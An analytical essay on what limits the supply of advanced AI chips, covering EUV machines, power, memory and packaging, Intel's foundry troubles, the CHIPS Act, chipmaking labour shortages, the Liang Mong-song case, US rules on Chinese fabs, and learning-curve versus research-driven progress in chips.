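Yet buyers have more ways around a power shortage than around an EUV shortage. They can generate electricity on site, use smaller and less efficient turbines, or build in another country. They can also afford the extra expense. An AI data centre that draws one gigawatt costs around $50 billion, mostly for chips and servers, while a gas-fired plant of that size costs perhaps $2.5 billion, so paying double for the plant would add about 5 per cent to the total. However, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024),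 by the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that power would be the tighter limit. By 2030 it would allow a training run of up to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, while chip supply would allow one about four times as large.

### Why the bottleneck keeps moving

| Input | Recent output | Plans | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 nm wafers at TSMC | 41% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | 2 nm output to more than double in 2027; four more 3 nm fabs by the end of 2028 | 2–3 years, less on a prepared site |
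| Standard EUV machines | 44 in 2025, about 65 in 2026 | about 85 in 2027, 110 in 2028 | 12–18 months per machine, longer to expand suppliers |
| HBM | below demand | new factories in 2027 and 2028 | 2–3 years |
| CoWoS packaging | 70,000–80,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 (analysts' estimates) | large increases every year | 1–1.5 years |
| Power for data centres | varies by region | on-site generation, new grid connections | 1–2 years on site, often longer from the grid |

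In 2023 a shortage of packaging equipment, which joins processors to memory, limited the output of AI chips. Wafers were not scarce. A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of the H100, then Nvidia's main AI processor. Even if only half the chips worked, two million H100s would have needed about 67,000 wafers, and TSMC's 5-nanometre lines could process well over a million a year.

The main limit in 2025 is less clear. Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, names power and data centres as the tightest limit, and Nadella's complaint is consistent with that. But packaging capacity was also still tight, according to Futu's (2025) summary of TSMC's October 2025 call. Different buyers probably faced different limits, with Microsoft waiting for buildings while companies with finished buildings waited for chips.

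Patel names wafers and memory as the constraints for 2026. Memory prices support this, although memory looks scarcer than wafers partly because TSMC chooses to charge less than its customers would pay. Wei's remarks in July suggest that packaging is the constraint for at least some customers. He hoped that Intel's packaging would help TSMC sell more wafers, which makes sense only if those customers could get more wafers than anyone had room to package. Wafers, memory and packaging are probably all about equally short now. If so, a large increase in any one of them would achieve little without the other two.

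Lead times explain the order of the shortages. In 2023 AI chips were a small part of TSMC's business, so the company could shift wafers to them from other products while it built packaging lines. As AI's share grew, there were fewer wafers left to shift. Packaging lines and on-site power plants take a year or two to add, so investment eases those shortages first. The shortages that remain are in whatever takes longest to expand, currently fabs, memory factories and the EUV machines that both need. If this is right, the bottleneck will move less from now on than it did between 2023 and 2026.

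### Intel had the money

Intel spent heavily but lacked TSMC's other advantages. From 2021 to 2024 its capital expenditure was more than $90 billion, about three-quarters of TSMC's. Yet its foundry business lost over $13 billion in 2024 alone, and by then Intel was paying TSMC to make some of its best processors.

Intel's 10-nanometre process reached large volumes in 2019, about three years late, because its engineers could not get the yield high enough. Intel was highly profitable at the time and made nearly all the world's server processors, so it had both capital and buyers. Spending more on fabs would not have fixed the yield.

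After 2021, the lack of customers mattered more. Intel began building capacity for outside clients before it had signed many of them. In July 2025 its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wrote to employees that the company had "invested too much, too soon" and without adequate demand. He cancelled planned factories in Germany and Poland and slowed construction in Ohio. But customers stayed away largely because of Intel's earlier delays. Changing foundries takes about five years, so chip designers who had seen Intel miss its dates had good reason not to risk switching to it.

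So technology was the original cause, but the shortage of customers continued after the technology improved. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that in July 2026 Intel was using its latest process, 18A, to make laptop processors in volume in Oregon. Intel printed some layers of these chips with High-NA EUV machines, a newer type that prints finer details, and got yields equal to those of the standard machines. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt High-NA until 2030 because it is waiting for costs to fall. TSMC still has the customers even though Intel has the more advanced machines, so owning the best equipment isn't enough to attract them.

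Intel's prospects look better in late 2026 than they did a year earlier. In 2025 it warned that it might abandon its next process, 14A, if no large outside customer signed up; it now plans to use 14A in 2028. Its packaging is attracting interest because TSMC's packaging capacity is full, and in July an analyst told Wei that several American companies were talking to Intel and Samsung. Those talks may not lead to orders, however, and the processors in ASML's announcement are Intel's own. By Wei's estimate, outside customers who commit in 2026 would reach high volume around 2031.

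### What the CHIPS Act bought

The United States has tried to attract fabs with public money. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for factories and a tax credit worth a quarter of a company's investment (35 per cent for buildings and machines entering service from 2026). By January 2025 the government had signed awards worth about $33 billion, including $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC, $6.2 billion for Micron and $4.7 billion for Samsung. In August 2025 it converted Intel's unpaid grants into shares.

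Companies receive the grants as they reach milestones. When the government had signed most of the awards, only one new leading-edge fab, TSMC's first in Arizona, was in volume production. Intel's new Arizona fab followed in late 2025. TSMC's second is due in 2027 and its third in 2028 at the earliest, and Intel expects its Ohio site to start in 2030 or 2031. The capacity running four years after the law passed is small for $33 billion, but a fab takes three years or more to build in the United States, so it would be unfair to expect much more by now.

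TSMC has built more slowly in Arizona than in Taiwan. It broke ground for its first large 5-nanometre fab in Tainan in January 2018 and reached volume production about 27 months later. Its first Arizona fab took about 43 months, from April 2021 to late 2024, partly because of labour trouble. *No Permits, No Fabs* (John VerWey, 2021) found that fabs built since 1990 took an average of 736 days to construct in the United States and 654 in Taiwan. American fabs built in the 2010s averaged 918 days. VerWey blames much of the difference on permits, and TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has complained that every step in Arizona needs a permit.

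The cost difference is larger. In January 2023 Huang said that the building and its facilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. Machines cost about the same everywhere, so if a Taiwanese fab costs 100, with 25 for the building and 75 for the machines, the American one costs 175 to 200. This estimate is probably too high for TSMC's later Arizona fabs, since the company has learned from building the first.

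These costs reduce profits but don't prevent building. According to 张's transcript, the overseas fabs will lower TSMC's gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, rising to 3 or 4 points over the next few years. If the overseas fabs bring in a tenth of revenue, a company-wide loss of 2 points would mean their gross margin is 20 points lower than that of the Taiwanese fabs, but still almost 50 per cent.

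It is hard to tell how much of this capacity exists because of the CHIPS Act. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, two years before the law. It has since raised its planned investment from $65 billion to $265 billion without a comparable increase in grants, and Financial Express links part of the increase to a trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan. The subsidies probably affected where companies built more than how much they built. This is almost unavoidable while EUV machines are scarce, because any machine TSMC installs in Phoenix is unavailable to its fabs in Tainan.

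### What a doubling of investment could achieve

Suppose all makers of advanced chips and memory doubled their planned capital expenditure now and kept it doubled. To estimate the extra output, we need to know how fast capacity would grow anyway. In July an analyst cited TSMC's plans to expand 3- and 5-nanometre capacity by about 25 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, and 2-nanometre capacity by 70 per cent a year from 2026 to 2028. Wei replied that the figures were now bigger. However, the number of EUV machines will grow by only about 23 per cent a year, although any increase in machine speed would add further capacity. The calculation below uses 25 per cent for all advanced capacity, so 100 units today become 195 in three years and 305 in five.

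It also assumes that machines delivered in one year add output in the next, and that packaging and power keep pace. If toolmakers could deliver everything on order, the doubling would double each year's new capacity from the second year on. They can't, so the more realistic case assumes that their deliveries exceed current plans by 10 per cent in the first year, 30 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and 80 per cent in the fourth.

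| Time after the doubling | Extra output if toolmakers deliver everything | Extra output with limited machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2–3% | 2–3% |
| 3 years | 36% | 8% |
| 5 years | 59% | 29% |

The first-year gain is a guess at what upgrades and extra testers could do. Even the middle column stays well below 100 per cent, because the extra money adds to new capacity and leaves existing fabs as they are. The difference between the columns is the effect of the machine shortage. In the limited case, much of the extra money would at first go unspent or raise the price of machines.

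The delivery percentages are the weakest part of the estimate, because neither ASML nor Zeiss has said how much it could produce with unlimited orders. The assumed growth rate matters less. If capacity were going to grow by 40 per cent a year anyway, the extra output in the limited case would be 11 per cent after three years and 38 per cent after five. If TSMC alone doubled its spending, its output would rise by more than the table shows and world output by less, because some of its extra EUV machines would otherwise have gone to Samsung, Intel or the memory makers.

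## Is chipmaking short of skilled people?

The estimate for doubled investment is based on the assumption that builders, technicians and engineers would be ready whenever the machines arrived. That is more plausible for workers a chipmaker can train in weeks than for those who need many years of training.

### Three kinds of skill

Construction workers and technicians need the least specialised education. A fab's builders include electricians and pipefitters who know how to work in a cleanroom, and its technicians install, calibrate and repair the machines. Nearly 80 per cent of technicians' qualifications take six months to two years, according to *Chipping Away* (2023), a report that the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Economics.

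Process engineers develop and adjust the steps that turn a wafer into chips. They usually have a degree in a subject such as chemical or electrical engineering, but employers reported in a government survey that engineers new to the industry need one to two years of further training (cited in Karsten and Koslosky, 2026, *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*).

A much smaller group knows how to get a new process node working. An advanced chip goes through roughly a thousand steps. If each step left 99.9 per cent of the chips intact, only 37 per cent would survive all of them; at 99.99 per cent, 90 per cent would. The engineers have to find the few steps that are slightly wrong, but a fault may not show up until weeks later and may come from two steps that are harmless on their own.

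Much of the skill in chipmaking is *tacit knowledge*, which people have but cannot fully write down. A process recipe lists temperatures, gas flows and times, but it leaves out most of the settings that engineers tried and abandoned, and a newcomer can't learn from it which odd readings matter. Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly. When it moved a process to another fab, it reproduced even details like the length of pipes, because nobody could be sure which details affected the yield.

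Engineers acquire this knowledge by working on new nodes, and a company introduces one only every two or three years. Working on three nodes from start to finish therefore takes six to nine years, and very few companies offer that experience. Universities can't shorten that time much by admitting more students. The knowledge is also spread across a team, so a rival that hires one person gets only part of it.

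### The forecasts of a shortage

*Chipping Away* projected that the American chip industry would grow from 345,000 jobs in 2023 to about 460,000 in 2030, and that 67,000 of the new jobs might go unfilled. Oxford Economics first estimated gaps across the whole American economy by comparing yearly job openings with the number of graduates in suitable subjects. For engineers and computer scientists, it also allowed for foreign graduates who leave the country and people who work outside their field. It then applied these gaps to the number of people the chip industry would need to hire.

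| | Openings a year, all industries | Graduates a year | Gap | Chip industry hires, 2023–2030 | Unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 69,409 | 55,762 | 20% | 134,300 | 26,400 |
| Engineers | 67,455 | 40,813 | 39% | 69,000 | 27,300 |
| Computer scientists | 139,502 | 85,259 | 39% | 34,500 | 13,400 |

So the 67,000 figure is mostly a forecast about American technical workers in general. The method assumes that chip companies will fail to fill the same share of jobs as other employers, whatever they pay. It also requires a new graduate for each opening, an assumption that Oxford Economics itself called imperfect. When a technician leaves a car factory for a fab, the method counts the vacancy at the car factory but doesn't count the technician as supply for the fab. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* warns against treating the workforce as fixed, because growing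 industries attract capable people from other work.

The headline figure of 58 per cent is also misleading. It divides the 67,000 unfilled jobs by the 115,000 new ones, but Oxford Economics derived the 67,000 from 238,000 hires, most of them replacements for people who leave. Of those hires, 28 per cent would go unfilled.

By 2026 the forecast of job growth looked less accurate than the forecast of a gap. American chip manufacturing had 203,900 jobs in 2023, 204,100 in 2024 and 194,200 in 2025, according to government data in FRED's *Employment for Manufacturing*. At the projected growth of 4.2 per cent a year, it would have had about 221,000 in 2025. Even growth of 2.1 per cent, which Oxford Economics also modelled but considered unlikely to be that low, would have meant about 213,000. These figures exclude chip designers. Employment in a broader category that includes other electronic components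 also fell, from about 401,000 jobs at its 2023 peak to 368,400 in March 2026, according to AMTEC's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026).

Employment fell more because of layoffs than because companies couldn't replace workers who left. Intel announced about 15,000 job cuts in August 2024 and more the following year. Delays to new fabs, such as Intel's in Ohio, have also postponed the expected increase in hiring.

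The newest forecast is much larger. The consultancy McKinsey, the industry group SEMI and a training network funded by the National Science Foundation expect the United States to need about 189,000 additional chip workers between 2026 and 2030 but to find only 62,000. Quinn's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* gives the shortfall as 127,000 to 157,000. The higher figure probably leaves out the roughly 31,000 workers expected from CHIPS Act-funded programmes, since the two figures differ by about that number.

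Such gaps may not be hard to close. The same study projects that Arizona will be short of 5,900 engineers and 4,200 technicians by 2030, but about 5 per cent of the state's engineers in related industries and 2 per cent of its comparable technicians would be enough to fill those jobs. Whether they switch to chipmaking depends largely on what chip companies offer.

Industry bodies benefit from announcing shortages. If the government pays for training or admits more foreign engineers, companies can fill jobs without raising wages as much. The Semiconductor Industry Association recommended both. *Chip worker shortage puts U.S. semiconductor boom on the brink* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the newer study called for continued public funding. Their numbers may still be right, but these groups have less reason to study how far higher pay would close the gap.

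### Pay, bonuses and vacancies

Only about 3 per cent of American engineering graduates enter the chip industry. Typical pay there is $127,000 to $187,000, according to SEMI figures in TechRadar's *'We just don't see that there's enough technical people in the pipeline'*. Pay may still be a problem, contrary to TechRadar's conclusion, because an engineer compares the offer with what a software or AI company would pay.

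A better test is whether wages rise when demand for workers suddenly increases. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* summarises a study that attributes about 15,000 jobs in the core chip industry to the law. If employers were competing for a fixed number of workers, we would expect the law to have raised chip wages too, but the researchers found no evidence that it did. Companies may have recruited from elsewhere or been slow to adjust pay, so this is only moderate evidence against a general shortage.

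The number of jobs the law created is disputed. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) contrasts the study's estimate with the Semiconductor Industry Association's figure of 70,000, which covers jobs since 2020 and also includes those linked to tax credits and other incentives.

Chipmakers did not have unusually many vacancies before the new fabs opened. In 2022, according to Karsten and Koslosky, 5 per cent of engineering positions were unfilled and chip manufacturers were short of about 13,000 people, including 7,000 engineers. Across all American employers that year, 6 to 7 per cent of jobs were vacant. Karsten and Koslosky also searched advertisements from January 2023 to April 2025 and found only 3,441 for chip manufacturing jobs, about 120 a month. Their search was strict and will have missed many advertisements, but the results do not suggest a hiring boom.

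The evidence of a shortage is stronger for engineers than for technicians. In the McKinsey study, 73 per cent of employers reported significant difficulty hiring engineers, compared with 48 per cent for technicians. More than 900 people completed a ten-day technician course in Arizona, and a sizeable share of those surveyed were still looking for work because employers had slowed their hiring. The number of American master's degrees in subjects relevant to AI hardware fell by 0.3 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022, according to the Council of Economic Advisers.

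Pay has risen much more visibly in Asia. Techzine reports that TSMC expected to raise employee bonuses by more than 30 per cent on average in 2026. For 2025 it had set aside about NT$206 billion ($6.5 billion), about 47 per cent more than for 2024. SK Hynix agreed with its union in September 2025 to distribute a tenth of its operating profit to employees, without a cap. Its operating profit that year was about 47 trillion won, so the payout came to roughly 140 million won (almost $100,000) per employee, part of it deferred.

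These bonuses are mostly a share of profits. TSMC's net profit and bonus pool both rose by about 46 per cent in 2025, so the larger bonuses don't show that engineers had become scarcer. They do make it harder for rivals to hire those engineers away. TSMC's workforce has also kept growing, from about 76,000 employees at the end of 2023 to about 84,000 a year later.

### What happened in Arizona

TSMC's first large Arizona fab is the best-known case of a labour shortage delaying chip production. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, announced that production would start in 2025 instead of 2024 because too few workers had the skills to install the machines. TSMC planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan to help.

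Arizona's construction unions disputed this. They accused TSMC of using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign labour, complained about safety and management on the site, and asked members of Congress to block about 500 visas. In December 2023 the two sides agreed on training, safety and a preference for local workers, but TSMC could still bring in specialists.

Both accounts may be partly right. Karsten and Koslosky also report that projects in Arizona and Ohio were delayed by a shortage of skilled tradespeople, particularly electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience. But Arizona had plenty of construction workers, including some who had built fabs for Intel. They lacked experience with TSMC's methods, and TSMC had little experience managing American building sites.

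The fab then did better than the dispute suggested, starting volume production in late 2024, ahead of the revised date. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that Rick Cassidy, head of TSMC's American business, had said the fab's yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. This is TSMC's own figure for early production, but no later evidence suggests that American staff make the process unworkable.

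This success depended on moving people between the two countries. TSMC had sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for training, often for a year or more, and in the summer of 2024 about half of the 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. TSMC already had thousands of people who knew how to run a mature process, and copying it abroad would have been far harder without them. Samsung and SK Hynix are now also bringing in Korean staff temporarily, according to TechRadar.

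### Liang Mong-song

If a few people hold most of the knowledge behind a new node, a company that hires one of them should improve. Liang Mong-song's two changes of employer seem to test this. According to AppleInsider, he spent nearly 20 years at TSMC and was important in its work on FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that reduces current leakage. He left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for the top research job.

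He taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, then joined Samsung in July 2011. In early 2015 Samsung began mass-producing 14-nanometre FinFET chips, several months before TSMC's comparable 16-nanometre process was ready. CDRinfo reports that TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, conceded in January that his company would trail in FinFETs that year.

TSMC asked the courts to bar Liang from disclosing its trade secrets, from giving Samsung information about its research staff, and from working for Samsung before the end of 2015. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a Taiwanese law firm's account, explains that the first court granted the orders on trade secrets and staff information but refused to bar him from working for Samsung because his non-compete agreement had expired. The appeal court granted that order too, and Taiwan's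 Supreme Court upheld its decision in August 2015. The courts did not decide how much of Samsung's progress was due to Liang.

The technical evidence is suggestive, but one of the processes it covers predates Liang's arrival at Samsung. According to an account reprinted in the newsletter valueinvesting2, a report in the case found that Samsung's 45-, 32- and 28-nanometre processes increasingly resembled TSMC's, with seven key process areas nearly identical. Apple was already selling iPads with 45-nanometre Samsung chips in April 2010, fifteen months before Liang joined. Any similarity at 45 nanometres must have come from advice he gave earlier, from other people, or from the two companies solving the same problem in the same way.

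Other factors also helped Samsung lead in 2015. It spent heavily on research and had worked for years with IBM on new processes. It saved time by reusing much of the wiring from its 20-nanometre process for its 14-nanometre chips. TSMC had put much of its effort into 20-nanometre chips without FinFETs. Liang may well have shortened Samsung's development by a year or more, but Samsung would probably have produced FinFETs without him.

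In October 2017 Lien and Shen reported, in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?*, that Liang had moved to SMIC, China's largest foundry, which wanted his help with FinFETs. SMIC was then struggling with 28-nanometre chips. It began making 14-nanometre chips in volume in late 2019, and in July 2022 analysts at TechInsights found a SMIC chip made with a 7-nanometre process. Huawei put a more complex 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a phone in August 2023. In late 2025 TechInsights found that a chip in another Huawei phone was made with a denser process, though not as dense as TSMC's 5-nanometre process from 2020.

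In a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, Liang claimed to have taken SMIC from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, work that would normally take more than ten. SMIC persuaded him to stay. He had an obvious interest in making that claim, and he also mentioned that more than 2,000 engineers had worked with him.

SMIC had planned since 2015 to have 14-nanometre chips in production by 2020. It met that target with Liang, but we can't tell how late it would have been without him. It also had generous state funding, Huawei as a determined customer and other former TSMC engineers, and three companies had already shown that the approach worked. But SMIC had no EUV machines for 7 nanometres, which makes skill a more likely part of the explanation there. The case supports the view that an experienced leader can speed up a company that already has money, machines and many engineers.

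### The ban on Americans in Chinese fabs

In October 2022 the United States tried something like the reverse experiment. A rule from its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. It also barred "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and people living in the United States) from supporting the development or production of advanced chips in China without a licence. The law firm Covington (2022) lists the thresholds as processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM (ordinary working memory) at 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers.

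American toolmakers immediately withdrew their support staff from at least SMIC and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT, according to The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022). Fortune (2022) wrote that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and specialists with American citizenship, and IDTechEx's *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector* describes resignations among senior managers. RSIS (2022), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought the loss of people might be irreversible.

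Chinese chipmaking still advanced. Besides SMIC's processors, TechInsights found YMTC flash memory with more than 200 layers and, in early 2025, a new generation of CXMT memory. The departures did not stop these companies, but they may have slowed them or reduced their yields, which the companies don't publish.

The size of any slowdown is hard to estimate because the same rule also restricted machines. If a fab produced fewer chips in 2023, it might have lacked a deposition machine, the American who used to maintain it, or spare parts. Even when the toolmakers withdrew, fabs lost service as well as people. The machine controls also had gaps at first, and Chinese companies stocked up on Dutch and Japanese equipment before those governments tightened their own rules. Some Americans obtained licences, and administrative staff were exempt, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans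 to continue working*. China's chip output had a record fall in August 2022, two months before this rule, though TechSpot took the fall as a sign that restrictions were working.

SMIC had also made its first 7-nanometre chip before the rule took effect. By then its Chinese engineers had learned much of what foreign colleagues could teach them, so an earlier ban might have done more damage.

### Volume, new nodes and new companies

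A shortage of technicians can delay a particular fab by months, but it is unlikely to limit world chip output for long. Labour is a small part of a fab's cost. Samsung expects to create about 3,500 jobs at its two fabs in Taylor, Texas, where it planned in 2024 to invest about $37 billion. At $157,000 each, the middle of SEMI's range, those employees would cost $550 million a year. Paying them 50 per cent more would add $275 million a year, or about 7 per cent of the yearly cost of the investment if it is spread over ten years. A chipmaker with full order books can afford that, and it can retrain workers from other industries while it builds the fab.

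Process engineers are scarcer, especially in the United States. Higher pay at one fab may just draw them from another, so the shortage could limit how many fabs open at once. For now, the wait for EUV machines limits expansion more than hiring does, and TSMC has hired thousands of people a year.

For new nodes, experience matters more than headcount. Intel's thousands of process engineers could not prevent the delay to its 10-nanometre process. A few people with the right experience might have helped, as Liang apparently did at SMIC. But he was helping companies develop technology that others had largely explored, so his career gives little indication of how much faster TSMC could develop a node that nobody has made before.

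Talent most clearly affects which companies can make advanced chips. A new entrant needs a large team that has done similar work, and most such teams are at TSMC, Samsung or Intel. But a company can also license a process or learn one from another firm. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, licensed Samsung's 14-nanometre process in 2014 after having trouble with its own. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up founded in 2022, sent about 150 engineers to learn a 2-nanometre process from IBM and showed working prototype transistors in July 2025. It plans volume production for 2027, which will be much harder.

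But expertise alone doesn't keep a company at the leading edge. GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018, although its engineers were well advanced in developing it, because it didn't expect to earn back the cost of the fabs. There are few advanced chipmakers because capital and customers are scarce, as well as talent. SMIC had state money and a captive market, and for a company in that position, people like Liang can determine whether it succeeds.

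## Do more researchers or more production make chips better?

Liang helped Samsung and SMIC catch up with technology that other companies already had. It is harder to say what would make the best chips improve faster. Economists have two explanations for past improvement. Chips may get better because companies do more research, in which case hiring more researchers should help. Or manufacturers may learn by making chips, in which case larger orders should lower costs even without more researchers.

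### Two laws that fit the same data

Moore's law relates progress to time. Forecasters apply a more general version to all kinds of technology, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year:

C(t) = C₀ e^(−mt)

C₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then and m is the yearly rate of decline. The usual explanation is that companies do research every year.

Wright's law replaces time with experience. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how aeroplanes became cheaper as a factory built more of them. If x is cumulative production (all the units made so far) and C₁ is the cost of the first unit, then

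C(x) = C₁ x^(−b)

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The percentage by which the cost falls, 1 − 2^(−b), is the *learning rate*. If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 per cent.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at better ways of building a fixed design. Later researchers applied his formula to whole product categories. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launches, calls these broader relationships experience curves because they also include new designs and manufacturing methods. The improvement that an experience curve links to production may therefore come from research.

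The two laws are also hard to tell apart statistically. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, then x = x₀e^(gt), and Wright's law becomes

C = C₁ x₀^(−b) e^(−bgt)

This is Moore's law with m = bg. Suppose a factory's cumulative production doubles every year and its costs fall by 20 per cent a year. An economist could attribute the falling costs to either time or experience, and both explanations would fit the data perfectly.

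The predictions of Wright's law and Moore's law would differ only if production stopped growing. Say a factory made 200 units this year, which brought its total to 400, and makes another 200 in each of the next two years. Its cumulative production grows by 50 per cent in the first of those years and 33 per cent in the second. Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by 12 per cent and then 9 per cent, while Moore's law still predicts a fall of 20 per cent a year.

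Such interruptions are rare in the data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used cost and production figures for 62 technologies to test how well six formulas would have predicted later costs from earlier ones. Wright's law narrowly did best. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law predicts too high a cost, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. So a good forecast from Wright's law doesn't show that larger orders would lower the cost of chips.

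### What it took to keep Moore's law going

The best-known evidence on research comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. They added up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers worldwide, including some that have since disappeared. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they used patents to estimate how much of the budget went to chips. They then divided total spending by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of graduates the industry could have hired with its research budget.

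This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35 per cent a year. That is the continuous growth rate implied by doubling every two years (ln 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.35).

These figures give the *return to research*, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the effort put into it. Effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or ln 18 ÷ 43 = 6.7 per cent a year. The technology grew by 35 per cent a year, so the return is 35 ÷ 6.7, or about 5.

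The result depends on whose budgets count. The table uses the alternatives that Bloom and colleagues tried.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | 18-fold | 6.7% | 5.2 |
| Only each firm's share of chip patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer specialist firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.2 |
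| Main measure, with those firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, by share of chip patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |

Intel does not represent the industry well because in 1971 it was a young company with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending. The return is between about 4.5 and 7 on the other measures.

### How can research get harder and still pay off?

Bloom and colleagues present chips as an example of falling research productivity. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip still took two years to double, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, the number would have doubled about every 40 days by 2014. This seems discouraging for anyone who hopes to speed up progress by hiring more researchers.

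But productivity can fall quickly simply because the industry has made so much progress. In the model they use, the growth rate of a technology is

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

A is the level of the technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The number β measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. For growth to stay constant, effort has to grow β times as fast as the technology, so the return to research is 1/β. For chips β is about 0.2.

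With β at 0.2, each doubling of transistor numbers requires 2^0.2 times the effort of the previous one, or about 15 per cent more. For the American economy as a whole, they estimate β at 3.4, so each doubling of overall productivity requires more than ten times the effort of the previous one. By this measure, chip research has been unusually rewarding. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy only because chipmakers increased their effort so quickly and went through so many doublings.

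If the industry doubled its research effort today and kept it at twice its previous path, the effect would depend on whether the extra researchers were as useful as the existing ones. Some would repeat each other's work or have to wait for the same experiment to finish. Economists describe this by replacing research effort, S, with S^λ. Bloom and colleagues mostly assume that λ is 1, so doubling the effort doubles the speed of research at first. If λ were 0.5, the initial gain would be 41 per cent.

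| Time after effort doubles | Transistor numbers relative to trend, λ = 1 | Transistor numbers relative to trend, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 years | 7.7 times | 3.2 times |
| Very long run | 32 times | 32 times |

The historical return of 5 is compatible with either column, because a lower λ implies a lower β. We can't determine which column is right from the past trend, since the industry never suddenly doubled its effort. For forecasts over the next five years, which column is right matters more than whether the return is 4.5 or 7. In the slower case, doubled research would put chips less than two years ahead of trend after five years.

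### Why the return could be lower than 5

Research spending is an imperfect measure of talent because it also pays for machines and test wafers, and the 18-fold increase includes them. The estimate therefore covers what happens when companies increase research as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of hiring more engineers.

Some of the progress may also have come from outside the industry, since an advance in chemistry or optics can improve chips even though no chipmaker paid for the research. Bloom and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine their finding that research productivity fell, because outside help would make research look more productive than it was. But it would make the return of 5 too high, because that figure credits the industry's own effort with all the progress. If a third of the growth in transistor numbers would have happened anyway, the return would drop to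 about 3.5.

Errors in the early data could have the opposite effect. If the 1971 figures leave out more research than the 2014 figures, effort grew more slowly than it seems and the return is higher.

The choice of measure matters for forecasting because doubling the number of transistors on a chip rarely makes it twice as useful. If usefulness grew only with the square root of the number of transistors, the return would be about 2.6. This also makes the comparison with the whole economy less impressive, because economists measure the economy's productivity by the value of what it produces rather than by a count such as the number of transistors.

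Chip research looks least productive when measured by the cost per transistor. According to industry estimates that Asterisk reproduces, that cost stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre node, and has since risen. Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but buyers had to pay for the extra ones. If those estimates are right, chip research since 2011 has not increased the number of transistors a dollar buys. The research has still had benefits, since newer transistors use less energy and AI chips have improved in other ways.

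### What memory makers learned by producing

The classic study of learning in chip factories is Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994). It uses quarterly sales from 32 DRAM makers between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of chips, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits.

With experience, chip factories improve mainly by raising the yield, the share of chips that work. Early in a chip's life as many as 90 per cent may be defective, and later fewer than 10 per cent. If the cost of processing a wafer stayed the same, that improvement alone would cut the cost of a working chip to about a ninth.

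Irwin and Klenow had no figures for companies' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. Memory chips of one generation are nearly identical and sell at the same price, so in their model a company with a larger market share must have lower costs. With the price sensitivity they assumed, a company with 18 per cent of the market would have costs 10 per cent below the price. Using market shares as well as prices avoids the common mistake of attributing a fall in prices to learning when it happened because new competitors squeezed profits.

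They found an average learning rate of 20 per cent, compared with the 28 per cent that people in the industry often quoted. Companies also learned from each other, though a company learned only about a third as much from a chip made by a competitor as from one it made itself. They learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. Japanese companies, which many Americans feared at the time, learned no faster than others.

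Suppose a company has made a quarter of all the chips of one generation. If its own production counts as 1, its competitors' production is 3 and adds about 0.9 to the company's experience, for a total of 1.9. Doubling its own production raises this total to 2.9 and lowers its costs by about 13 per cent. Its costs fall by the full 20 per cent only if its competitors double their production too.

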